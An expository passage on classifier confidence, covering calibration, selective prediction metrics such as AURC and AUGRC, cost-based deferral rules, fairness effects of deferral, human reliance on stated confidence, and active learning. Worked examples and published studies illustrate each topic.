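The classifier's confidence on errors, o, could be almost anything between 0 and 1, which puts its doubt on correct answers, u, between 0.11 and 0.27. So its average confidence was between 0.73 and 0.89 when it was right, but could have been very high or very low when it was wrong. You would need the two histograms or an AUROC to tell which, but the study concentrates on calibration.

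Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on shifted images. One set contains ImageNet images with 19 kinds of damage, such as snow, blur and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, all the models became less accurate. The ECE of the older models rose, as earlier research would suggest, but the ECE of the newer ones fell. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, and that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

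This apparent robustness comes partly from two errors that cancel. Shifted data usually lower accuracy more than confidence, which offsets a model's initial underconfidence. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77 on familiar images, and blur lowers these to 0.70 and 0.68. Its confidence gap shrinks from −0.09 to −0.02, though it now makes more than twice as many errors. The same blur would have moved an overconfident model's gap further from zero. The newer models also have a real advantage, because their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy than the older models' confidence did. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely shifted images.

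The hardest set, ImageNet-A, exaggerates the contrast with at least one older model. Its makers chose its 7,500 natural photographs because a ResNet got them wrong, so a ResNet is bound to look overconfident on them. The results on ImageNet-V2 and on damaged images don't have this problem, and they show a contrast in the same direction. All these sets contain only familiar classes, so they don't show how confident the newer models are about objects from unseen classes.

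The pattern didn't carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the models on breast ultrasound, skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, with between 780 and about 109,000 images per task. ResNet and ConvNeXt, which both build up an image from small local patterns, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformer models on all four tasks. When the researchers damaged the skin images, calibration error rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. A hospital that chose ConvNeXt because it is underconfident on ImageNet couldn't assume it would still be underconfident after retraining.

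This suggests that the behaviour on ImageNet comes from the models' training and not from their design alone. The authors mainly suspect long training on large collections of similar images, together with methods that vary the training images or discourage extreme scores. But they tested only six models, which differ in several ways, and they didn't try to isolate a cause. Training on a larger collection can't be the whole explanation, because the Vision Transformer was also first trained on the large version of ImageNet. The three newer models had all appeared by 2023, so "current" was already a loose description of them in 2025.

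Underconfidence has also been reported in models such as CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text. To classify a photograph, they compare it with a short description of each class and choose the class whose description matches best. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes the probabilities taken directly from these similarities as nearly uniform. It adds that ordinary classifiers typically become somewhat overconfident on shifted data, in line with the older results.

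The probabilities are nearly uniform mostly because the similarities differ by such small amounts. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.3 to the right description and 0.2 to each of 99 others. Applying softmax directly gives a confidence of 0.011, barely above the minimum of 0.01. Multiplying all the similarities by 100 first raises the confidence to 0.996 without changing the answer. Whether such a model looks underconfident or overconfident therefore depends on the multiplier chosen, so any report of its confidence profile needs to state the multiplier.

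## Deciding when to answer and when to defer

The harm done by a badly scaled confidence score depends on how people use it. One common use is to let a classifier answer the cases it is confident about and defer the others to a person, or to a slower but better program. Researchers call this selective prediction.

### Coverage and selective risk

A selective classifier answers a case if its confidence reaches a threshold and defers it otherwise. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, define the two standard measures of the result. Coverage is the share of all cases that the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

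coverage = answers given / all cases,

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. It ends at 100% coverage, where selective risk equals the ordinary error rate.

Suppose a hospital has enough staff to check a quarter of its cases, so the classifier has to answer the other 75%. Classifier C answers the 750 cases to which it gives 0.9 confidence and gets 75 of them wrong, so its selective risk is 10%. A gives 950 cases the same top confidence, so the hospital has to pick 750 of them at random, and 19.5% of those will be wrong on average. B answers its 50 most confident cases and 700 of the rest, for a selective risk of 19.8%. D's selective risk stays at 20% because all its scores are equal.

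C and E therefore halve their error rates. E's inflated scores do no harm when the threshold is set by coverage. A, B and D do about as well as they would if the hospital chose the cases to check at random.

### Two areas under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, summarises the whole curve. To calculate it, sort the N test answers from most to least confident and let Rᵢ be the error rate among the first i. Then

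AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

A lower AURC is better. Suppose five answers, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The error rates for the top one, two, three, four and five answers are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average to an AURC of about 0.197. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the AURC would be 0.4 on average, the same as the overall error rate.

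Luo and colleagues also use an equivalent formula that shows how much each error contributes. An error in place j adds 1/i to every Rᵢ from i = j onwards. Its weight is therefore 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N, and the AURC is the sum of these weights over all the errors, divided by N. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place has a weight of 7.49, one in 500th place has 0.69, and one in last place has 0.001. An error in the most confident answer therefore counts almost 11 times as much as one halfway down the list.

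Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) objected to this uneven weighting in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. They proposed replacing selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of cases instead of the number answered. The area under the resulting curve is the AUGRC. An error in place j adds 1/N to every point from j onwards, so its weight falls evenly from 1 for the most confident answer to almost 0 for the least confident. The AUGRC is the average share of all cases in which the classifier would give a wrong answer that nobody checks, if you chose the coverage at random.

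These are the values for the five classifiers, averaged over random orders for equal scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk at 75% coverage | 19.5% | 19.8% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| AURC | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.114 | 0.200 | 0.114 |
| AUGRC | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.100 | 0.063 |

By AURC, B looks better than A, although it has a slightly higher selective risk at 75% coverage. The difference comes from B's 50 most confident answers, only 10% of which are wrong. They make up just 5% of the cases, but they are the first to enter the calculation and count in every Rᵢ after that. The AUGRC is the same for A and B, because for a large test set it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

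AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × error rate².

For C, this is 0.266 × 0.16 + 0.02 ≈ 0.063. The AUGRC therefore ranks equally accurate classifiers in the same order as the AUROC, but it also penalizes lower accuracy. Traub and colleagues found that switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of confidence scores on five of their six datasets.

Luo and colleagues defend the heavier weight on confident errors because those errors remain when someone raises the threshold. This is a good reason if the classifier will answer only a small share of cases, but it seems a poor one at 75% coverage, where most of the weight falls on differences that don't affect the result. Anyone who knows the coverage they need can compare the selective risk at that coverage instead of using either area.

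### What an error costs and what a deferral costs

A user may have no fixed coverage in mind, only a sense of how bad an error is compared with deferring. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, trace the idea of letting a classifier abstain to Chow's (1970) paper on the best trade-off between errors and rejections. The rule associated with that paper takes a few lines to derive.

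Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a deferral costs d. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average, and deferring costs d. Deferring is cheaper when 1 − p > d, so the rule is to defer when

p < 1 − d.

With d = 0.3, the classifier should defer every case with less than a 70% chance of being right. If d is 0.5 or more, a two-class classifier should never defer, because its chosen class always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

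The rule needs the true probability of being right, but in practice the user has only the confidence score. The next table shows what happens if the user treats the score as that probability, with d = 0.3 and 1,000 cases:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 950 | 50 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of errors | 185 | 5 | 75 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of deferrals | 15 | 285 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
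| Total cost | 200 | 290 | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| Total after recalibration | 200 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 |

Answering every case has a total cost of 200, and only C has a lower cost. A defers 50 cases, but it would have answered 35 of them correctly, so the deferrals cost as much as the 15 errors they prevent. B, which is underconfident, lets only 5 errors through but has the highest cost, because it defers 950 cases and would have answered 755 of them correctly. E never defers, because even its doubtful answers have a confidence of 0.95.

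Recalibration replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score. E's 0.95 becomes 0.5, which is below the threshold, so E defers at that score and its cost falls to 150. B's 0.5 becomes 0.795, so B answers everything, at a cost of 200. Its cost can't fall further, because the answers at each of its scores have at least a 70% chance of being right. A's lower score becomes exactly 0.7, where answering and deferring cost the same.

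So good discrimination is enough when the threshold is chosen to reach a given coverage, but the classifier also needs to be calibrated when the threshold depends on the consequences of answering or deferring. A user with labelled test data can make up for poor calibration by choosing a suitable cut-off, such as 0.97 for E, but that works only while those consequences stay the same. If they vary between cases, as when a mistake would harm some patients more than others, each case needs its own threshold and the scores have to be calibrated.

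### When calibration and ranking disagree

Luo and colleagues argue that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, as D and E illustrate. They also trained two versions of the same language model on questions whose answers require combining several facts, rewarding the first for stating calibrated confidence and the second for being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On new questions of the same kind, the first was better calibrated (an ECE of 0.05 against 0.24), but the second had the lower AURC (0.44 against 0.51). On the tenth of questions each version was most confident about, the second was right 66% of the time and the first 53.5%.

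Albzour and Lam found the same split in 917 images of Pap smear cells that a classifier had to label normal or abnormal. They compared the better of two neural networks with an ensemble that averaged the probabilities from both.

| | Single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells flagged | 21 | 11 |

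The ensemble had worse calibration but half the AURC. Averaging pulls confidence towards the middle, which can make it too low, but it also lowers the ensemble's confidence when only one of the two networks is confidently wrong.

They point out that, when answers were ranked by confidence, the ensemble made no errors until coverage reached 72.8%, while the single network made its first at 18.3%. Each figure depends on a single image, the one the classifier got wrong with the most confidence, so the gap is weaker evidence of a practical advantage than its size suggests. They also pooled results from five separately trained and rescaled versions of each classifier, whose confidence scores may not be comparable. Pooling raised the single network's AURC from 0.0045 to 0.0072 and hardly changed the ensemble's. The AURCs of the separate versions are better evidence for the ensemble, which had the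 lower AURC in all five.

Neither AURC nor the simple cost rule distinguishes between kinds of error. Albzour and Lam point out that in cervical screening, missing an abnormal cell is worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss counts k times as much as a false alarm, the single network's weighted errors total 10k + 21 and the ensemble's total 14k + 11, so with no deferral the single network is better whenever k is greater than 2.5. Deferral could change this. Checking would require plotting the weighted errors against coverage instead of the number of errors, which Albzour and Lam suggest as a next step.

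Sometimes a target error rate determines the threshold. If the scores are calibrated and trusted, a threshold of 0.75 guarantees an average accuracy of at least 75% on the answers given. Otherwise, finding the threshold requires labelled data. Luo and colleagues did this with their language models, which correctly answered 57 to 59% of multiple-choice questions from medical examinations. They looked for a threshold that gave 75% accuracy on 1,272 questions, then applied it to 1,273 new ones.

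No confidence threshold worked for a third version of the model, which had been rewarded only for correct answers. Even at its maximum confidence of 1.0, it was right only 66.6% of the time. Rescaling its scores lowered the maximum to 0.62 but left the accuracy there at 66.6%, because the same answers still had the highest score.

The calibrated version met the target on the first set of questions but fell to 72.2% on the second set. The version trained for ranking scored 78.9% on both, and Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that it controls errors better. This evidence is weak because, at these thresholds, the models answered only 18 (1.4%) and 38 (3.0%) of the questions in the second set. The approximate 95% intervals for their accuracy are 49 to 88% and 64 to 89%, so either model's true accuracy might be above or below the target. People would also have to answer at least 97% of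 the questions themselves.

### A robot that must stop or go

Grimmett and colleagues tested whether an introspective classifier leads to better decisions when some errors are much worse than others. A detector gives the probability p that there is an object in the robot's way, such as a pedestrian or a red light, and the robot must either stop or go. Stopping when there is no object has a loss of 1, driving on when there is one has a loss of k, and correct decisions have a loss of 0.

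Going costs p × k on average and stopping costs 1 − p, so the robot should stop when

p > 1 / (1 + k).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. With k = 3 it is 0.25, and with k = 1,000 it is about 0.001. Stopping counts as deferral here because it is safe but causes some loss each time. The same detector would need a very different threshold for automatic emergency braking, where Grimmett and colleagues consider an unnecessary emergency stop the worse error.

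They argue that engineers should set the costs and use the rule to choose the action, because costs are usually easier to state than a probability threshold. E does badly in this situation because the rule relies on the probabilities being accurate.

The researchers applied the rule to their detectors of traffic lights, pedestrians and cars, and raised k from 1 to 10 million. The test set for traffic lights had 2,500 background patches, so a robot that always stopped would incur a total penalty of at most 2,500. When k is 10 million, the penalty for one missed light is 4,000 times as large.

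The journal paper opens with a chart of catastrophic decisions. It appears to show 44 for the support vector machine with a straight boundary, 17 for the one with a curved boundary and 10 for LogitBoost. The Gaussian processes and the random forest, which average over many boundaries, have none. A later correction replaced this chart, which had looked like strong support for introspection.

The fault was in how the support vector machines' software converted scores to probabilities. The software never returned a probability between about one in a million and 0.0025, and it reported some values that belonged in this range as less than one in a million. Suppose a detector should have given a pedestrian a probability of 0.001. With k = 10,000, the threshold is about 0.0001, so the robot should stop. If the software returns less than one in a million instead, the robot drives on and incurs a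 penalty of 10,000.

After the repair, both support vector machines made better decisions, especially the one with a curved boundary, but they still made serious mistakes on pedestrians. On traffic lights, the one with a straight boundary still made worse decisions than every other classifier except LogitBoost. More runs showed that the Gaussian process with a straight boundary also made catastrophic decisions on cars. The random forest was the only real classifier that avoided catastrophic decisions on all three datasets, and its probabilities are so rarely extreme that the robot stops for almost everything.

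The argument for introspection assumes that most of a classifier's errors lie near p = 0.5, where even a moderate penalty makes the robot stop. The correction compares two simulated classifiers, and the one that is wrong only near 0.5 never did worse than the other at any value of k. This result follows from how the researchers built the classifiers, so it confirms the reasoning but doesn't show that real classifiers behave that way.

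The assumption also becomes less relevant as k grows. With k = 1,000, the robot stops for a pedestrian whether the detector gives a probability of 0.4 or 0.01, though the second is a much more confident error. It fails to stop only when the probability is below 0.001. The average confidence on errors, the AUROC and the share of errors near 0.5 give little information about these few extreme cases, so a classifier can do better than another on all three measures and still be the only one of the two to cause a crash.

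A test set of this size also cannot show whether such extreme probabilities are right. To be 95% sure that objects are present in fewer than one in 10 million of the cases the detector classifies as clear, you would need about 30 million such cases with no object in any of them. The largest of the three test sets had 24,000 images. At the upper end of the range, the experiment therefore mostly compares how the classifiers' formulas and software produce tiny probabilities. Designers could keep a robot from relying on these probabilities by capping the confidence of any single detector and requiring a second sensor to confirm that the way is clear before the robot drives on.

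### Groups that lose from deferral

Deferral can lower the average error rate while raising it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose as the classifiers deferred more cases, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

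This tends to happen when a classifier relies on a clue that is misleading for one group. In one of the collections, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier that relies on the background will be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land. Its few correct answers for such birds are likely to have low confidence, so it defers them first.

In an invented example, each answer has a margin, which is positive if the answer is right, negative if it is wrong, and further from zero the more confident the classifier is. The margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier defers every case with a margin between −1 and 1.

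| Average margin in the group | Accuracy with no deferral | Accuracy with deferral | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The gap between the first group and the last grows from 44 to 64 percentage points. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric distributions that meet a regularity condition, as the normal distribution does, deferral helps a group whose accuracy without deferral is above 50% and hurts one whose accuracy is below 50%.

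The groups also differ in how often the classifier answers. This may help the last group if a careful person handles its deferred cases, but hurt it if deferral means a long wait. When the researchers instead trained classifiers to be about equally accurate on all groups, deferral improved accuracy for every group. It therefore helps to draw a risk-coverage curve for each group before using deferral as a safeguard.

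A model's owner can also use deferral to discriminate on purpose. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows that an owner can make a model artificially uncertain about chosen cases while keeping its accuracy high. A lender, for example, could have a model "defer" applications from a certain district and never look at them again. The model is right about those cases more often than its confidence implies, so a calibration check can reveal the manipulation. Rabanser combines this check with a cryptographic proof, so that an owner can't submit an unmanipulated model for the audit and use another one afterwards. The check works only if the audit data include enough of the affected cases.

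### Rare conditions in intensive care

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested deferral on a public collection of records and chest X-rays from intensive-care patients. Their models estimated whether each patient had each of 25 conditions. The main model, MedFuse, used both records and X-rays and distinguished patients with a condition from those without it better than models that used only one.

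Deferral didn't help as it should have. Lechuga López and colleagues used an ordinary AUROC to measure how well the probabilities separated patients with a condition from those without it, rather than right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.739 when the model answered everything, but only 0.705 over a range of deferral thresholds. For many conditions, the results stagnated or got worse as the model deferred more cases. The measure may account for part of this. The researchers note that at extreme thresholds the remaining patients are nearly all in the same group, which makes an AUROC unstable.

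They attribute the failure to severe miscalibration for patients who have a condition, especially a rare one, which the overall calibration error hides. MedFuse's average ECE was only 2.1 percentage points, but when they calculated it separately, it was 49.2 points for patients who had the condition and 8.9 for those who didn't. Deferral tended to give worse results for conditions with a higher calibration error among patients who had them. Two other models that combined records and X-rays showed the same pattern.

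The gap between 2.1 and 49.2 is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it seems, because separating patients by the true answer produces such a gap even in a perfectly calibrated classifier. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and a classifier answers "no" for all 1,000 with a confidence of 0.93. It is right 93% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But its error is 93 points for the 70 patients with the condition, where it is always wrong, and 7 points for the other 930, where it is always right. When the model uses only the records, its figures for one condition, "other upper respiratory disease", are very close to these. Its ECE is 1.0 point overall, 91.9 for patients with the condition and 6.2 for those without.

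So at least for the rarest conditions, the problem may be poor discrimination rather than poor calibration. The model gives nearly everyone the same confident "no", whether or not they have the condition, much as D gives every answer the same score. This would also explain why temperature scaling, a common form of recalibration, left the result of deferral at 0.705.

Patients are at risk under either explanation, because a rule that defers uncertain cases won't refer the patients whose condition the model misses. One remedy is to weigh the losses from each decision, as with the robot. If a missed condition counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.05, a patient with a 7% chance of having the condition should see a doctor, even though the model is 93% sure that they don't have it. Lechuga López and colleagues limit their conclusions to this one collection and task, so the failure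 may not be typical of medical models.

### How far a classifier is from ideal deferral

An ideal ranking would put every right answer above every wrong one. With C's accuracy of 80%, the selective risk would then be zero up to a coverage of 80%, and the AURC would be about 0.021 instead of 0.114. Rabanser calls the distance between the real curve and this ideal the selective classification gap, and splits it into five sources of error:

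- Noise in the cases themselves. If two patients have identical scans and only one is ill, no score can put the right answer above the wrong one.
- A model too simple to capture how the evidence relates to the answer.
- Ranking error, where the confidence scores order the cases differently from their true chances of being right.
- Chance variation from having a limited amount of data.
- Practical causes, such as details of the implementation or a shift in the data.

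The split explains why C's 75 confident errors may or may not be avoidable, though the reliability diagram looks the same either way. If every answer in C's upper group really has a 90% chance of being right, the errors come from noise, and nobody can remove them without better evidence about each case, such as a second scan. If the group mixes answers with a 99% chance and answers with a 60% chance, C has a ranking error, and a better confidence score could find many of the mistakes.

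Rabanser stresses that calibration alone can't fix ranking errors. The analysis also gives a reason not to judge a classifier only by its distance from the ideal, since a large gap may be the best anyone can achieve on a very noisy task.

### How people act on stated confidence

The cost rule gives deferral a fixed cost, d, but the person who checks a deferred case can also be wrong. If checking a case costs 0.1 and the checker gets 20% of the deferred cases wrong, then d is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The checker's usual error rate may understate their error rate on deferred cases, because cases that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too.

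In many workplaces, the program shows its answer and its confidence, and the user decides whether to follow it, without a fixed threshold. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) studied this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, with people and a model that were about equally good at the task. Showing the confidence score helped people trust the model more when it was likely to be right, but this alone didn't make the joint decisions more accurate. They suggest that the gain also depends on whether people have information that the model lacks. If the same cases are hard for both, a person warned that the model is unsure still has to guess.

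Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence that an AI stated with its advice in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*. People followed overconfident advice too often and ignored underconfident advice that was right, and they had difficulty noticing that the confidence scores were miscalibrated. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the advice was. This helped them recognise bad calibration, but they then relied too little on the advice. Their decisions didn't improve, so telling people about miscalibration is a poor substitute for correcting the scores.

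In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), however, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people made better decisions when a model appeared more confident than it was, even if its original scores were well calibrated. They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, then adjusted the model's stated confidence to get the best final decisions. The result held in four tasks with images, text and tables.

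The two results are compatible if people tend to give advice too little weight, because some exaggeration would then correct for this. But exaggeration makes wrong advice more persuasive too, so its value depends on how often the confident answers are wrong. If C stated 0.99 instead of 0.9, people would be more likely to accept 675 right answers and 75 wrong ones. The same change in A would affect 765 right answers and 185 wrong ones.

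## Choosing which examples a person should label

Engineers can add a person's labels for deferred cases to the training data, so that the classifier does better on similar cases. Labels can be expensive. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of $6.40 for accurately outlining the objects in one image. In active learning, engineers use the classifier's output to decide which labels are worth buying.

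### Uncertainty sampling

The most common method, uncertainty sampling, works in a loop:

1. Train the classifier on a small labelled set.
2. Run it on a pool of unlabelled cases and record its confidence in each answer.
3. Ask a person to label the least confident cases, either a fixed number of them or all those below a threshold.
4. Add the new labels to the training data and retrain.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out or new labels stop helping.

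Some versions rank cases by entropy. Others use margin sampling, which picks the cases with the smallest gap between the two highest class probabilities.

The person never sees a confident error, so it gets corrected only if labels for other cases happen to change the classifier's answer. When a classifier is underconfident, many of the queries are about cases it had already classified correctly. Mund and colleagues consider confident errors the more serious problem for active learning, since doubt about correct answers only makes it less efficient.

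The table shows the first round for the five example classifiers, treating their 1,000 cases as the unlabelled pool. The first row gives the expected number of errors among the 100 least confident cases, with ties broken at random. The other rows show what happens if the person instead labels every case with confidence below 0.7.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found with 100 queries | 24.7 | 20.5 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
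| Cases below 0.7 | 50 | 950 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors among them | 15 | 195 | 125 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors not queried | 185 | 5 | 75 | 200 | 200 |

A's first 50 queries go to its answers at 0.5, of which 15 are wrong. The other 50 are drawn at random from the 950 answers at 0.9, and 50 × 185 / 950 ≈ 9.7 of those are wrong, for a total of about 25 errors. Choosing 100 answers at random from the whole pool would find 20, so A and B gain little from uncertainty sampling. E does as well as C with a fixed number of queries, but it produces no queries with the threshold.

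The number of errors among the labeled examples is only a rough guide to how much a classifier learns from them. A label can also help when the classifier was right but uncertain, because it confirms where the boundary between two classes lies. Fifty labels for nearly identical errors may teach the classifier little more than one label would.

### Finding traffic lights in Paris

Self-driving cars often rely on maps that mark permanent features such as traffic lights, and people usually enter these features by hand. In *Driven Learning for Driving*, Triebel and colleagues used active learning to reduce this work. They compared a support vector machine with the Informative Vector Machine, a faster variant of the Gaussian process classifier, on video from a car driven through central Paris.

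The researchers wanted to compare the usefulness of the two classifiers' queries independently of the quality of the classifier that learned from them. They first trained both classifiers on the same 200 traffic lights and 200 background patches. Each classifier then selected up to 50 of 1,000 new images for labelling, choosing only those with a normalised entropy above 0.97, which means a confidence below about 0.6. The researchers then trained a new classifier of each type on each of the two enlarged training sets.

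Over 100 repetitions, both types of classifier had better precision and recall when trained on the examples the Informative Vector Machine selected. This is good evidence that its selection was more useful. But the researchers set a maximum of 50 queries rather than a fixed number, so an overconfident support vector machine may have found fewer cases above the threshold and requested fewer labels. Part of the benefit could then come from the number of labels.

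A second experiment ran for 11 rounds, with ten background patches for every traffic light. The Informative Vector Machine started with a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall, than the support vector machine, but overtook it by the third round and stayed ahead. For both classifiers, choosing uncertain images raised the score faster than choosing images at random. In the first round, the images the Informative Vector Machine classified most confidently were all background, mostly plain surfaces such as tarmac, and those it classified least confidently were all traffic lights. Three rounds later, it was also very confident about traffic lights.

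The researchers attribute the advantage to introspection. This explanation is less certain because the two types of classifier differ only slightly in the corrected results of Grimmett and colleagues.

### A boosting method for active learning

Gaussian process classifiers are slow to train, which matters when a person is waiting for the next query. Mund and colleagues therefore modified a fast boosting method to make fewer confident errors. Their method, online Confidence Boosting, develops an idea from 2013. It combines many weak learners, each a small random forest, and updates them one training case at a time.

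Each training case starts with a weight of 1. The weak learners train one after another, and after each one the algorithm multiplies the case's weight by e⁻ᵃ, where a, called the agreement, measures how well that learner's prediction fits the label. A case that the learners keep getting wrong gains weight, so later learners adapt to it more strongly.

With k classes, standard gradient boosting uses

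a = probability of the true class − 1/k.

Confidence Boosting uses the learner's uncertainty h, which runs from 0 to 1:

a = 1 − h if the prediction is right,

a = −(1 − h / (k − 1)) if it is wrong.

With ten classes, a wrong prediction in the standard method can raise the weight by a factor of at most 1.11, and can lower it if the true class came a close second. In Confidence Boosting, a wrong prediction raises the weight by a factor between 2.4 and 2.7.

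The factor's range is narrow because the formula divides the uncertainty by k − 1. Mund and colleagues made this change because it improved accuracy. With two classes, the factor would range from 1 for a completely uncertain error to 2.7 for a certain one. With ten classes, the method penalizes all errors heavily and confident ones only slightly more.

They tested it on four standard datasets and two from robotics, one with 58,372 depth images of household objects in 17 classes and one with laser scans of a car park. These are the error rates, averaged over 100 runs:

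| Dataset | Standard, random labels | Standard, active | Confidence Boosting, random labels | Confidence Boosting, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects | 27.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Car park | 26.7% | 14.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| USPS | 15.4% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 7.3% |
| Letter | 26.3% | 18.8% | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| Pendigits | 15.9% | 9.8% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| DNA | 14.1% | 8.7% | 8.1% | 7.2% |

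On all six datasets, Active Confidence Boosting had the lowest error and a lower average confidence on errors (o) than active standard boosting. The learning curve for Pendigits, which plots error against the number of labels, shows that it reached lower errors with fewer labels. On DNA, a Gaussian process classifier did better still, with an error of 5.5%, but took much longer to run.

Mund and colleagues conclude that less overconfidence makes active learning work better, but the table supports this only weakly. Confidence Boosting with randomly chosen examples already beat standard boosting with active learning on every dataset, so most of the improvement came from the new training method, not from better queries. If better queries were the main cause, active learning should reduce error more for Confidence Boosting than for standard boosting. It did so only on Pendigits, and only slightly.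 Across the datasets, active learning cut the error of standard boosting by 27 to 45% and that of Confidence Boosting by 7 to 39%.

### A threshold that follows the profile

A fixed threshold works badly for some profiles, such as B and E. Mund and colleagues therefore reset it in every round, using the confidence histograms from earlier rounds. They raise the threshold from 0 until the share of errors below it equals the share of correct answers above it.

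For the three profiles in the first table of histograms, with answers spread evenly within each band, this gives the following thresholds:

| Profile | Threshold | Errors queried | Correct answers queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.92 | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Underconfident | 0.58 | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Introspective | 0.76 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 80 |

The adaptive threshold corrects for scores that are too high or too low overall. But with the overconfident and underconfident profiles, the queries still find errors no faster than random selection.

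The histograms also need labelled cases at all confidence levels. Outside an experiment, the person has labelled mostly uncertain cases, which are not representative. For example, half of C's 100 queried answers would be wrong, although its overall error rate is 20%. A separate random sample avoids this problem but uses part of the labelling budget.

### Recalibrating between rounds

Wenger and colleagues tested whether recalibration reduces the number of labels a classifier needs. They trained two Mondrian forests, a type of random forest that can learn from one case at a time, on laser scans of street scenes. They started each forest with 500 labelled cases, then obtained a label whenever the entropy of a prediction exceeded 0.25. For one forest, they set aside 250 labels at regular intervals to recalibrate its scores.

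The recalibrated forest was less accurate at first because it had fewer labels to learn from. By the end it was about as accurate as the other forest and had used about 10% fewer labels. Wenger and colleagues explain that recalibration made the forest less uncertain when its predictions were correct, so it requested fewer unnecessary labels.

This saving depends on the fixed threshold. Recalibration raises B's score of 0.5 to 0.795, so with a threshold of 0.7 the number of queries drops from 950 to zero. If the person always labelled the 100 least confident cases, a recalibration that kept the order of the scores wouldn't change which cases they labelled. The experiment doesn't show whether a better threshold for the uncalibrated forest would have saved as many labels. Wenger and colleagues present it only as a motivating example, with one dataset and one type of classifier, and leave open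 when to recalibrate and how many labels to use for it.

### Looking for confident errors

To find the errors that uncertainty sampling misses, someone has to check confident answers too. Researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns". An early approach, from 2015, was a game in which people earned money by finding websites that fooled a hate-speech classifier. Later methods group similar cases and direct more of the labelling to groups where errors have already turned up.

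Even a calibrated classifier makes some confident errors, so a single confident error doesn't show that a classifier is overconfident. If you check 20 random answers that a calibrated classifier gave with 0.95 confidence, you have a 64% chance of finding at least one error. Four or more errors would be much better evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated classifier would produce that many less than 2% of the time.

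Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, criticised earlier searches for ignoring this. They proposed a measure that divides the number of errors found by the number to expect from the stated confidence:

discovery ratio = errors found / sum of (1 − confidence) over the checked answers.

For 100 random answers at 0.9 confidence, the expected number of errors is 10. C would make about 10 errors, so its ratio of actual to expected errors would be 1, while A would make about 19.5, for a ratio of 1.95. For 100 of E's answers at 0.95 confidence, there would be 50 errors compared with an expected 5, for a ratio of 10.

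Their search method borrows from the problem of where to build warehouses, in which each warehouse should be profitable and every customer should have one nearby. Each error found earns a reward of log(1 / (1 − confidence)), which is 0.7 at a confidence of 0.5 and 2.3 at 0.9. The method subtracts the average distance from a case to the nearest error found, which encourages it to search in different places. Before each query, a simple model uses the labels so far to predict how likely each remaining answer is to be wrong, and the method picks the case with the highest expected gain.

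They tested the search on two sets of sentences about films, a set of Amazon reviews and a set of cat and dog photographs, with 100 queries each. The photograph classifier had seen no black cats in training. On the film sentences, where overconfidence was worst at fairly low confidence, the new method did about as well as three other methods, including checking the least confident answers. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where overconfidence was worst at high confidence, the new method usually did best. Its median discovery ratio on the photographs was 1.6 times that of checking the least confident answers.

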